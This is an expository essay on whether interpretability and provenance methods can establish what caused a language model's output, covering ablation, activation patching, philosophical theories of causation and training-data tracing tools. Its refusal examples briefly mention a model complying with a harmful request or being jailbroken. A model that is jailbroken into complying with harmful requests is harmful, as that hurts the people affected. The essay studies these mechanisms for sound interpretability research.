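# Can interpretability and provenance methods establish what caused a model's output?

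## What it means to ask where a model's output came from

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, continues the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Researchers use two kinds of methods to find out where such an output came from. Interpretability methods examine the computation inside the model. Provenance methods trace the output to source documents, training examples or the model that produced it.

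"Where did it come from?" has at least four meanings here. It can mean which words of the prompt affected the output. "Dallas" presumably did, since replacing it with "Oakland" ought to change the output to "Sacramento", whereas deleting "Fact:" might change nothing.

Asking where a model's output came from can mean asking which internal steps produced it. A model that names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas may have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it may have memorised a similar sentence whole. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence of the two-step route operating alongside a shortcut. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) starts from the general difficulty that two runs can reach the same answer by different internal paths, and an evaluator who sees only the answer cannot tell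 them apart.

Asking where a model's output came from can also mean asking which training texts made the model able to produce it. Many web pages must state that Austin is the capital of Texas. Finding one of them establishes a recurrence, meaning that the same pattern appears twice, but does not show whether that page contributed to the model's answer. Someone who finds the answer in a document, with no record of how it got there, may also want to know which model wrote it, or whether a person did.

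*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides the field along almost the same lines and puts all the sources into one expression, P(y | x, E, M, T, θ). This is the probability of an output y given the user's input x, any retrieved documents E, the model M, its training set T and its weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts. The expression lists T and θ side by side, but once training has fixed the weights, the training set affects the output only through them. The four answers are therefore compatible. Training texts shaped the weights, the weights and the prompt together determined the internal steps, and those steps led to "Austin". Each is a causal origin of the output, so a claim to have found "the" origin is incomplete if the kind is not specified.

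The answers have practical uses. When a model misbehaves, the repair depends on the cause. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a request. The model may have represented the request as toxic, or it may merely have reacted to the mention of a demographic group. In a copyright dispute, it matters whether a passage came from the plaintiff's text or from another text with the same words. Auditors need evidence they can inspect. *DataDignity* (2026) ranks candidate source documents for a given output and offers the rankings for human review, but warns that a high rank is not a definitive causal claim.

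### How a transformer produces a token

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes transformers' computation in a form that suits questions about causes.

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it looks up an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, a running total to which every later part of the network adds something. The network itself is a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, also known as a feedforward block). If x is the residual stream on entry to a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer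 computes

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and passes x″ to the next layer.

Each block contains several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a "query" vector for the current position and a "key" vector for that position and each earlier one. It multiplies the query with each key and converts the results into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of transformed information from these positions, and adds the sum to the current position. In the example, the model must produce its answer at the last token, "is", and information about Dallas can reach that position only through attention heads.

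The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix of weights, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the values of the block's neurons. These values are activations, a term that covers any number or list of numbers the network computes at an internal site while processing an input.

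After the last layer, another matrix turns the final residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, and "Austin" had logit 12, "Dallas" 9 and "Houston" 8, the probabilities would be about 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The program either draws a token at random with these probabilities, which is called sampling, or takes the most likely one. It then appends the token to the text and starts again. Each computation from tokens to logits is called a forward pass.

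Because every block adds to the same running total, Ferrando and colleagues can write the logit of "Austin" as a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP block and one for the original embedding. Each term measures only what a component contributes directly, so the largest term may not be the main cause. A head in an early layer may add almost nothing to the logit directly and still supply the information that a dozen later components depend on.

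### How training sets the weights

Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts from random values and a large body of text. The training program runs the model on a batch of that text and computes a loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the text says that the capital of Texas is Austin and the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.2, the loss on that token is 1.61; at 0.9 it would be 0.11. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient, which states for every weight how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

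θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the size of the step. The program repeats this over the whole body of text, and developers usually add further rounds of training on conversations and instructions.

This procedure has two consequences for tracing an output's origin. First, the developers do not know how the finished model does most of what it does, as Anthropic acknowledges in its blog post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, because the training process found the strategies and left them in the weights without explanation. Second, the weights do not record which text changed them. A page about Texas slightly shifts an enormous number of weights, and these shifts mix with those from every other page, so the explicit link between text and source is gone by the time the model answers a question, as *DebugLM* (2026) observes. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and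 colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still call identifying the training data that most influenced an output a "fundamental open problem".

### Observation and intervention

Suppose a researcher records a model's activations on thousands of prompts and finds a neuron that is active whenever the answer is "Austin". The researcher can now predict the answer from the neuron, but doesn't yet know whether the neuron helps produce it. The neuron might respond to Texan place names and have no effect on anything downstream, while the answer depends on other neurons that respond to the same names.

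The statistical version of this problem is old. Figures on how often a symptom accompanies a disease cannot settle whether removing the symptom would remove the disease. Judea Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), marks the difference with a piece of notation. P(y | x) is the probability of y in cases where one *finds* that X has the value x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when somebody *sets* X to x. To define the second quantity, Pearl treats a causal system as a list of equations, one for each variable, such as

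x = f(z, u)

y = g(x, v)

where u and v stand for background factors. The operation do(x₀) deletes the equation for x, puts x = x₀ in its place and leaves the other equations alone. That is what an intervention is: one sets a variable to a chosen value and lets everything downstream run as usual. Since the factors that normally determine X no longer do so, a hidden common cause of X and Y can no longer make X look like a cause of Y.

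*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with models that refuse harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not compute refusal, because earlier layers may encode a different concept that affects both the activations and refusal. To test whether the layer plays a causal role, researchers overwrite its activations with chosen values, run the rest of the network and compare the refusal rate with the normal one. A clear change shows only that editing this site affects refusal under the conditions tested, and editing other sites may affect it too.

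An intervention can help answer each question about "Austin". For the prompt, one can delete a token or replace it, and see how the probability of "Austin" changes. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, recommends replacement. If a method picks out "France" as the important word in a question about capitals, one can change it to "Italy" and see whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". The notes recommend this check because many attribution scores come from gradients, which are computed without changing the prompt. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) classes all gradient-based scores as associational. That seems a little strict for a network, since a gradient does describe the response to a very small change in the input. But a very small change to the embedding of "Dallas" does not turn it into another word, so the gradient does not directly show what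 would happen with a different word.

For the internal steps, Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect of a component z on a prompt x as

m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where m is some measure of the output, say the probability of "Austin", z₁ is the value that z takes in the normal run, and z₂ is a substitute. For the training texts, the direct test is to remove a text, train the model again and compare the outputs. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this is the same idea as deleting a word or disabling a component, applied to a different part of the system. The cost is very different, though: deleting a word takes one more forward pass, and removing a text takes another training run. To identify the model, one can run the prompt through each candidate and compare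 the probabilities that they give to the output. On "Austin" this would achieve little, since any competent model gives it a high probability.

Within a forward pass, a neural network is unusually open to experiment. In medicine or economics, researchers have to guess which variables affect which, and they can rarely set one without disturbing others. In a network, the equations are known, and Mueller and colleagues treat its computation graph as the complete causal graph from input to output. Anyone with the weights can read or set any value in the graph and rerun the same input repeatedly with nothing else changed. Outsiders who use the model through a chat window can vary only the prompt. Even with the complete graph, explaining an output requires a description of billions of operations that is short enough to understand and still true of the network.

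### One output and a general tendency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) uses the term token causation (or singular, or actual causation) for claims about particular events, such as "The drought caused the famine," and type or general causation for claims about what tends to happen, such as "Drowsy driving causes crashes." Philosophers disagree over what makes either sort of claim true.

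Many interpretability experiments support general claims. For example, a researcher disables a component on several hundred prompts and reports the average change in the output. Someone investigating one harmful reply needs a claim about that reply, and the average may mislead them because a component can have a large effect on a tenth of the prompts and none on the prompt that produced the reply.

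Pearl's example of a question about a single case is whether the aspirin cured my headache. Formally, the answer is the probability that the headache would have persisted without the aspirin, given that I took it and the headache went away. In general, even an ideal randomised trial cannot determine this probability, because nobody can observe the same headache both with and without the pill. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls this counterfactual reasoning "imagining", as opposed to seeing and doing.

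We can come much closer to repeating a network's run than to repeating a headache, provided we keep track of the random numbers used in sampling. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) separates the fixed part of text generation from the random part. It uses the fact that sampling from softmax probabilities is equivalent to adding a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and choosing the token with the largest total. In the earlier example, the invented logits were 12 for "Austin", 9 for "Dallas" and 8 for "Houston". If the random numbers were 0.2, 0.9 and −0.3, the totals would be 12.2, 9.9 and 7.7, and the model would output "Austin". An intervention that lowered the logit of "Austin" by 2 would reduce its probability from about 94% to about 67% over many runs. But in this run, with the same random numbers, "Austin" would still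 have the largest total, 10.2 against 9.9 for "Dallas", so the intervention would not have changed the output.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied the method to two language models, GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, and found side effects that averages can hide. For instance, edits aimed at gender also changed unrelated continuations of the same text. They also concede that the Gumbel scheme is a choice, since other ways of adding randomness give exactly the same probabilities but different answers about what a given sentence would have been. Someone who runs the model can avoid this ambiguity by recording the random numbers used or by always taking the most likely token, but neither option is available to someone who has only the finished text.

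Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic, holding that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This looks too strong for an edit that researchers can carry out on a recorded prompt with recorded randomness, since rerunning the model shows the edit's effect. Their warning has more force when the claim is about a concept, such as that the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. Testing this requires knowing which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm, and repeated reruns of one prompt cannot establish that.

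## Philosophical criteria for telling a cause from a recurring pattern

Suppose a web page in a model's training set states that Austin is the capital of Texas, and the model later writes the same sentence. The pattern recurs and the page came first, but philosophers disagree about what else must be true for the page to count as a cause of the output. Process theories require a path that carries something from the cause to the effect, while dependence theories require that the effect would have been different without the cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that interpretability research assumes a dependence theory and so has that theory's known errors.

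### Regularities and causal lines

The simplest criterion is regularity, which says that C causes E if events like E regularly follow events like C. By this criterion, observing that a neuron is active whenever the model is about to answer "Austin" would be enough to show that the neuron causes that answer. Mueller rejects regularity theories because they end up equating causation with correlation. They would count a neuron as a cause even if it responded to Texan place names but affected nothing downstream.

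In 1913, Bertrand Russell dismissed the law of causality as a harmful relic, comparing it to the monarchy. In 1948, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* recounts, he brought causation back in the form of "causal lines", trying to separate the regularities that matter from the rest. A causal line is a series of events in which we can use some events to infer something about the others without knowing anything about their surroundings. A table's history is a causal line, since we can infer from its state now roughly what it was like a minute ago.

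Inference is a poor guide to causation. Russell himself mentioned two clouds of glowing gas that contain the same element. They emit the same spectral lines, so an observer of one can infer what the other emits, but neither affects the other. The philosopher Wesley Salmon added that most causal processes in the history of the universe have nothing to do with anyone's knowledge of them.

Shadows and moving spots of light are a harder case because they can fit Russell's description of a causal line without being causal processes. Philosophers call them pseudo-processes. When a searchlight turns, its spot moves smoothly and predictably along a distant wall, but because the lamp produces the spot at every point on the wall, the spot's earlier positions don't cause its later ones. If the wall is far enough away, the spot can even move faster than light, which no causal influence can do.

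A language model may contain many pseudo-processes. If neurons in layers 5, 10 and 15 all become active on prompts about Texas, the sequence looks like a signal passing through the network. The earlier neurons may indeed be activating the later ones, or each neuron may be responding separately to the word "Dallas", just as the lamp produces each spot on the wall separately.

### Marks and conserved quantities

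Salmon's 1984 remedy builds on Hans Reichenbach's idea that a causal process can transmit a mark, meaning a local change to its structure, and a pseudo-process cannot. If someone puts a red filter in the searchlight's beam, the light stays red all the way to the wall. If they hold the filter against the wall instead, the spot is red only while it passes the filter. Slightly simplified, Salmon's principle is:

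Let P be a process that would keep some characteristic Q between points A and B if nothing interacted with it. Suppose a single local interaction at A changes Q to Q*. P transmits this change, called a mark, to B if it shows Q* at B and at every stage in between, with no further interactions.

The principle excludes real causal processes. Sound exists only through constant interaction with a medium, and falling bodies and electric currents depend on fields, so none of them would continue unchanged without interactions. Dropping the ban on further interactions does not help, because somebody could then run along the wall holding the filter in front of the spot. The spot would stay red and so count as a causal process.

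The principle also counts pseudo-processes as causal, because Salmon never specified what a "characteristic" is. In the early morning, the leading edge of the Sydney Opera House's shadow is closer to the Harbour Bridge than to the Opera House. It later crosses the midpoint and becomes closer to the Opera House. This change comes from a local meeting between the shadow and a patch of ground, and it persists, so the shadow has transmitted a mark under the principle as stated.

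The exclusion is the bigger problem for transformers. Every block adds something to the residual stream, so no signal travels undisturbed, and Salmon's principle, taken literally, would rule out almost every internal path. The underlying procedure is still useful. Much of experimental interpretability resembles it, in that researchers change something at one point and check whether the change shows up further on. Some researchers also plant literal marks in training data.

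Phil Dowe based his theory on physics instead of marks. A causal process is the path through space and time of an object that possesses a conserved quantity, such as energy, momentum or electric charge. A causal interaction occurs where such paths meet and the objects exchange a conserved quantity. A shadow has a shape and a speed but no energy of its own, so it is not a causal process. The spot of light is not one either, because the energy belongs to the patches of wall it passes over.

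This theory has trouble with omissions. If a gardener kills a plant by not watering it, no energy passes from the inaction to the plant. Dowe calls such cases "quasi-causation" and analyses them with a counterfactual, roughly that watering the plant would have prevented its death. Jonathan Schaffer objected that if quasi-causation plays the same role as causation in explanations and decisions, it has the better claim to be called causation.

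Another difficulty is that physical interactions can link an event to an outcome it did not cause. Suppose the white ball on a billiard table picks up a chalk mark and then knocks the black ball into a pocket. Physical interactions link the chalk mark to the black ball's sinking, but as the philosopher James Woodward observed, the chalk did not cause it. Dowe responded by adding the condition that the exchanges along the path must connect the right quantities. Giving a rolling steel ball an electric charge is then irrelevant to a later collision, because no interaction links its charge to its momentum.

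Both difficulties are severe in a language model. A model may comply with a harmful request because a component that usually triggers refusal did not activate, which is an omission. And every multiplication in a computer moves charge through a chip, so physical processes connect practically every weight to every output, whether or not that weight mattered. One could look for a conserved quantity in the mathematics instead of the hardware. Mueller suggests that the state vector might serve in models that carry one from token to token, but he leaves open what the quantity would be in a transformer. Blocks can add to a transformer's residual stream without losing anything themselves, so it seems a poor candidate. John Norton also warns that anyone free to invent conserved quantities can make any process count as causal.

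### Causes as differences

Dependence theories don't require a path connecting cause and effect. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl trace these theories to David Hume's 1748 remark that without the first object, the second "never had existed". David Lewis turned this idea into a theory in 1973. In his theory, an event E depends causally on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. C is a cause of E if a chain of such dependences leads from C to E. Lewis determines what would have happened by comparing how similar possible worlds are to the actual one.

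The counterfactual test resolves the cases that were problems for the process theories. The plant would have lived if the gardener had watered it, so the omission is a cause of its death. The black ball would have sunk even without the chalk, so the chalk is not a cause of its sinking. The spot of light would have reached the end of the wall even if somebody had briefly blocked the beam halfway, so its presence at the halfway point did not cause it to reach the end.

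Woodward's interventionism explains causation in terms of experiments rather than similar possible worlds. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y without affecting it by any route that bypasses X. Critics call this circular, since "intervention" and "affect" are already causal terms. According to the philosopher Strandin, many of them consider the circularity fatal, while Woodward replies that his theory is non-reductive and stresses its usefulness in causal reasoning. The reply works well for individual activations in a network, because the code shows exactly what overwriting one of them changes. It works less well for a concept such as harm, because the code doesn't show whether an edit changed only the model's recognition of harm.

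Froeyman argues in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories* that Salmon's mark theory is itself a dependence theory. For Salmon, a process is causal because it can take part in causal interactions, and its ability to carry a mark is only how observers recognise it. Interaction is therefore the basic notion. Salmon defines an interaction as a meeting that changes a characteristic of both processes, where each process would have kept its old characteristic if they had not met. That condition expresses counterfactual dependence, and the definition contains nothing more basic, so causation in Salmon's theory amounts to counterfactual dependence.

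On this reading, the Opera House's shadow is a minor problem, because it shows only that the test for causal processes is unreliable. A defender of Salmon could answer that the theory has a separate half, the transmission of influence between interactions, which Froeyman sets aside rather quickly. Still, anyone who uses marks in practice needs a counterfactual, since finding Q* at B proves nothing if B would have shown Q* anyway. Dowe's theory does not collapse in the same way, but Froeyman argues that it adds nothing to David Fair's earlier proposal that causation is the transfer of energy or momentum. That proposal is of little help with the numbers in a network.

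Under the dependence criterion, the web page about Austin caused the sentence only if the model would not have written it had the page been missing from its training set. The model almost certainly would have written it anyway, because many other pages state the same fact. The same holds for each of those pages, so by this simple test none of them is a cause, even though the model learned the fact from them collectively.

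### A component with a backup

Philosophers call it overdetermination when several causes act together and fewer would have been enough. In the related case of preemption, one cause produces the effect, but a backup would have produced it otherwise. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, but we still want to say that Suzy broke it.

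The same thing can happen inside a network. Suppose component A writes the answer "Austin" into the residual stream. Component B, in a later layer, also has the information it needs, but writes the answer only if A has not. Let u = 1 mean that the prompt asks for the capital of Texas. Let A = 1 mean that A writes the answer, R = 1 that B has the information, B = 1 that B writes the answer, and O = 1 that the model outputs "Austin". The structural equations are

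A = u

R = u

B = 1 if R = 1 and A = 0; otherwise B = 0

O = 1 if A = 1 or B = 1; otherwise O = 0

In the actual run u = 1, so A = 1, R = 1, B = 0 and O = 1. The simple counterfactual test sets A to 0 and leaves the other equations unchanged. B then becomes 1, and O is still 1. By this test A did not cause the output, even though component A wrote it.

Halpern and Pearl developed a definition of actual causation for such cases, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In the modified version, X = x is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

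1. X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
2. There is a set W of other variables (possibly empty) such that, if we hold W at its actual values and change X to some other value, the outcome does not happen.
3. X is minimal, so that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

For component A, we choose W = {B} and hold B at its actual value, 0. Setting A to 0 then gives O = 0, so A = 1 is a cause. B's readiness, R = 1, is not a cause, because A still writes the answer when R is set to 0, so the output never changes, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

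Using logits brings the example closer to a real model. The invented logits in the previous section were 12 for "Austin", 9 for "Dallas" and 8 for "Houston". Suppose A contributes 5 of the 12. If B supplies the full 5 whenever A is inactive, then ablating A (removing its contribution) leaves the logit at 12. If we ablate A and also hold B at 0, the logit falls to 7, the probability of "Austin" falls from about 94% to 9%, and "Dallas" becomes the most likely answer. If B can supply only 3, ablating A alone lowers the logit to 10 and the probability to about 67%. A researcher would then see that A matters but underestimate how much.

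An experimenter can apply Halpern's definition directly by running the model normally, recording B, then running it again with A ablated and B overwritten with its recorded value. It is hard to know that B is the component to hold, because a network with only 100 components has about 10³⁰ possible sets W of components to hold. Holding every later component at its recorded value avoids the search, but it measures only what A contributes directly to the logit, so it misses components that work through others.

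The definition can also count too many things as causes. Suppose a component N adds a disturbance to the residual stream and a later component E cancels it. Removing N doesn't change the output, because E then has nothing to cancel. But if we remove N and hold E at its actual value, E still applies its correction, which may change the answer. N then counts as a cause of "Austin", although its only effect was a disturbance that E cancelled. Halpern discusses a similar case, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed, the victim survives only because of the antidote, so the bodyguard counts as having caused the survival. Halpern's solution is to disregard scenarios that are less normal than what actually happened, but it is not obvious what a normal combination of activations would be.

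The versions of the definition give different results in cases of true overdetermination. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match both reach a dry forest, and either would have burned it down. The earlier versions count each as a cause, because they allow us to test the lightning while supposing the match was absent. The modified version does not allow this, so it counts the lightning and the match together as the cause, and each as part of it. By the same reasoning, a page that states a well-known fact can be part of a cause of the model's answer even though removing that page alone would not change the answer.

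The verdicts also depend on the choice of variables. If the forest-fire model gains variables for how the fire started (by lightning alone, by the match alone or by both), then lightning and match each become causes under the modified version too. Halpern and Pearl call this dependence a feature, since it shifts the debate to which model better represents the situation. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes an anomaly in how the theory separates preemption from overdetermination. In a network the equations are known, but researchers still choose the variables. If they treat A and B as a single component, ablating it removes the answer, and the simple test identifies it as a cause.

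### What interpretability inherits

Mueller applies these problems to the usual practice of ablating one component at a time. Researchers have measured this kind of preemption, called self-repair, in language models. Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the active component and miss its backup. In the equations above, it finds neither, because B replaces A completely. His description fits a backup that replaces only part of A's contribution.

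Overdetermination can arise wherever a response levels off. Take two neurons with activations a₁ = a₂ = 10, and a later neuron whose activation is

b = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁ + a₂ − 5))

When both neurons are active, b is almost 1. Ablating either one alone lowers b only to 0.993, so a researcher would probably discard both as unimportant, but ablating both lowers it to 0.007. Mueller's own example is a question-answering task in which one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both push the model towards country names. The two neurons look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but more varied questions could distinguish them.

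He acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. But he rejects the argument that missing a few causes is acceptable. Models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and ablating one component at a time would then systematically miss those kinds. Testing every combination is impossible, so he recommends greedy searches over groups of components. He also recommends injecting a component's activation where it is normally absent to see whether the behaviour appears.

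Another inherited error is to count any chain of dependences as causation, as Lewis's theory does. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder. Lewis's theory still makes the boulder a cause of the survival. Similarly, one neuron in a network may strongly affect a second, and the second may strongly affect the output, while the first has almost no effect on the output. Mueller expects this to be common because many paths connect any two distant neurons. Dependence carries through a chain more reliably when everything has to pass through one bottleneck, such as the entire residual stream, but a bottleneck that large is hard to interpret.

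A study of Pythia 70M, a small language model, shows that researchers can miss steps in a model's computation when they keep only features (directions in activation space that seem to represent something) with a measurable effect on the final output. Earlier work had used this filter to find the features that lead the model to continue a numbered list with "4". It found a feature in layer 3 that promoted the next item in a sequence, but no earlier features that activated it. Mueller repeated the search with this feature's activation as the target instead. He found features in layer 0 for particular numbers, in layer 1 for sequences of numbers in any order, and in layer 2 for increasing sequences. He also found features for numbers inside citations, which may merely reflect how many citations the sample contained. Dropping the requirement to affect the output thus recovers missing steps but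 may also add irrelevant features.

### Three kinds of question about refusal

Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. In the refusal example of Joshi and colleagues, predicting refusal from a layer's activations is association, and overwriting those activations to see how often the model refuses is intervention. The counterfactual question is about a single event. After a particular prompt has jailbroken the model, meaning it got past the model's refusals, we ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt.

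Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder does not settle questions on a higher rung. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported. For example, a paper might show that patching a component changes the output and conclude that the component "encodes" a concept. The count depends on how readers interpret verbs like "encodes", and the researchers concede that some uses may be mere convention.

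Pearl evaluates a counterfactual in three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Joshi and colleagues illustrate them with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", asking whether it would have answered "Rome" if layer 5 had held the activations it has for "The Colosseum is in". Abduction uses the observed run to infer the background factors behind it. Action replaces the activations at layer 5. Prediction computes the new output with the background factors unchanged. In their view, ordinary activation patching performs only the action, because it lacks the structural model that the other two steps need. Partly for this reason, they call such counterfactual claims largely unverifiable.

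But if researchers have recorded the run, abduction only means looking up the prompt, the weights and the random numbers used in sampling. The structural model is the network's own code, which Joshi and colleagues themselves write as a series of equations, one for each layer. A rerun therefore completes all three steps, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware.

Their claim that a counterfactual must specify what stays fixed is stronger. The answer to "Would the output have been different without A?" is no if B is free to respond, and yes if we hold B at its recorded value. Both reruns are exact, but they answer different questions. Their paper lists the question of when patching matches a true counterfactual as an open problem. For a recorded run, patching seems to match one whenever the question names the activations to change, their new values and whatever else must stay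 fixed.

Questions about a concept, such as harm, are less specific, and a rerun can answer them only if we know which activations carry the concept. Copying all of layer 5 from the Colosseum prompt changes the city, but it may also change whatever the layer represents about the building's age or the country's language. To choose a narrower set of activations, we need examples in which the concept varies and other things do not. Joshi and colleagues explain that if every text that differs in sentiment also differs in topic, the data cannot separate the two. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can't be told apart until someone brings a magnet.

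Even a well-chosen edit can put a model in a state it never reaches by itself. Mueller describes a pair of neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Replacing both activations with their averages moves the pair to the centre of the circle, a state that no input would produce. The difficulty with single-case counterfactuals is therefore identifying which activations carry a concept and what values would represent its absence. "Largely unverifiable" fairly describes many claims about concepts, but not claims about specified activations.

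### Two models that produce the same sentence

Suppose two companies' models produce the same sentence. If it is "Austin is the capital of Texas", the match is almost no evidence of a causal connection, because any competent model can write that. A match on an odd and specific sentence is better evidence. One model may have learned it from the other's output, or both may have learned it from the same text.

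Reichenbach's common-cause principle deals with such coincidences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) states it, suppose that events A and B are positively correlated, so that

P(A and B) > P(A) P(B)

and that neither causes the other. Then they have a common cause C, and given C they are independent:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) P(B | C)

For instance, if two geysers a mile apart nearly always erupt together, one suspects a shared source underground.

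Suppose, for example, that we compare many pairs of models. In 10% of the pairs, both models trained on a certain obscure text, and in the rest neither did. A model that trained on the text produces the odd sentence with probability 0.5, and any other model does so with probability 0.01, so the overall probability for each model is 5.9%. If the two models in a pair were independent, both would produce the sentence in about 0.35% of pairs. Both actually produce it in about 2.5%, roughly seven times as often. Among pairs that trained on the text, both produce it 25% of the time, which is 0.5 × 0.5, so knowing whether the models trained on the text removes the correlation.

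That does not prove that the text was the cause. If the two companies bought the same data collection whenever they shared the text, accounting for the purchase would remove the correlation too, and the sentence might come from another document in the collection. Accounting for a real common cause may also leave some correlation. On a pool table, the balls can lie so that sinking the eight ball in one pocket almost always sends the cue ball into another. The player's shot causes both outcomes, but they remain correlated even given the shot.

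Not every correlation needs a common cause. San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* discusses Elliott Sober's counterexample to the common cause principle. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen steadily over time, so high levels of one go with high levels of the other, but they have risen for separate reasons. One reply is that two series with steady trends can look correlated without being probabilistically dependent, in which case the principle does not apply. Either way, someone who notices that two companies' models use the same phrase more with every release should allow for the trend before inferring a shared source.

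To show that the second model got the odd sentence from the first, a process theorist would want evidence of a route between them, such as a record that the second company trained on the first model's outputs. But those outputs may have been present without making a difference, like the chalk on the billiard ball. A dependence theorist would want the company to retrain the second model without them and see whether the sentence disappears. If the sentence remains, another copy of it may have taken over, as B took over from A, and the outputs could still be a cause under Halpern's definition. Checking this would require keeping the rest of training as it actually happened, but removing a text changes the weights, and so changes what the model learns from everything that comes after it. One could subtract the updates that came from the removed text and keep the rest, but the resulting weights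 might be ones that no real training run would produce.

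## Evidence from reading alone: text matches, decoded activations and models' own accounts

Retraining a model to see whether a sentence disappears from its output takes a lot of compute, so most investigations start by reading the training texts, the activations recorded during a run, and what the model writes about itself. Reading these takes little compute because it leaves the model's computation unchanged, but that also limits what it can establish.

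### Searching for the output's own words

The Allen Institute for AI has published the training data of its OLMo language models, so anyone can check whether a phrase in an OLMo reply appears in that data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this across 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool takes about 4.5 seconds for replies averaging 458 tokens.

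The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that begins there. To find the longest match starting at the word "Austin" in a reply, the program looks up where the text from "Austin" onwards would fall in the list. As in a dictionary, the entry that shares the longest opening with that text must be just before or just after that place, so one lookup is enough. The program repeats this from every token in the reply. It ignores matches that run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half, and drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

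Most of the remaining matches are stock phrases. To find the distinctive ones, OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of each match's tokens and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply. A match of two tokens that each occur once in a million (a product of 10⁻¹²) therefore ranks as more distinctive than a match of four tokens that each make up 1% of the training data (10⁻⁸). The tool then retrieves up to ten documents for each match it keeps and ranks them by how well their words fit the whole conversation.

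*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the procedure as a way to attribute memorised content, and gives a short biography of Celine Dion as an example. The matches include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988". Liu, Blanton and colleagues are more careful, warning against reading the retrieved documents as having a causal effect on the output and treating shared wording as a heuristic for likely influence. Many biographies of the singer presumably contain these phrases, and the model could have learned them from any of those. If a phrase occurs in more than ten documents, OLMoTrace picks ten at random, so there is no reason to expect the ten to include the most influential ones.

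Exact matching can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many programs share. The paper scored methods by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/r, where r is the true source's rank in the results. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method based on overlapping sets of fingerprints. OLMoTrace scored higher only on very short passages, which rarely contain a renamed variable or function.

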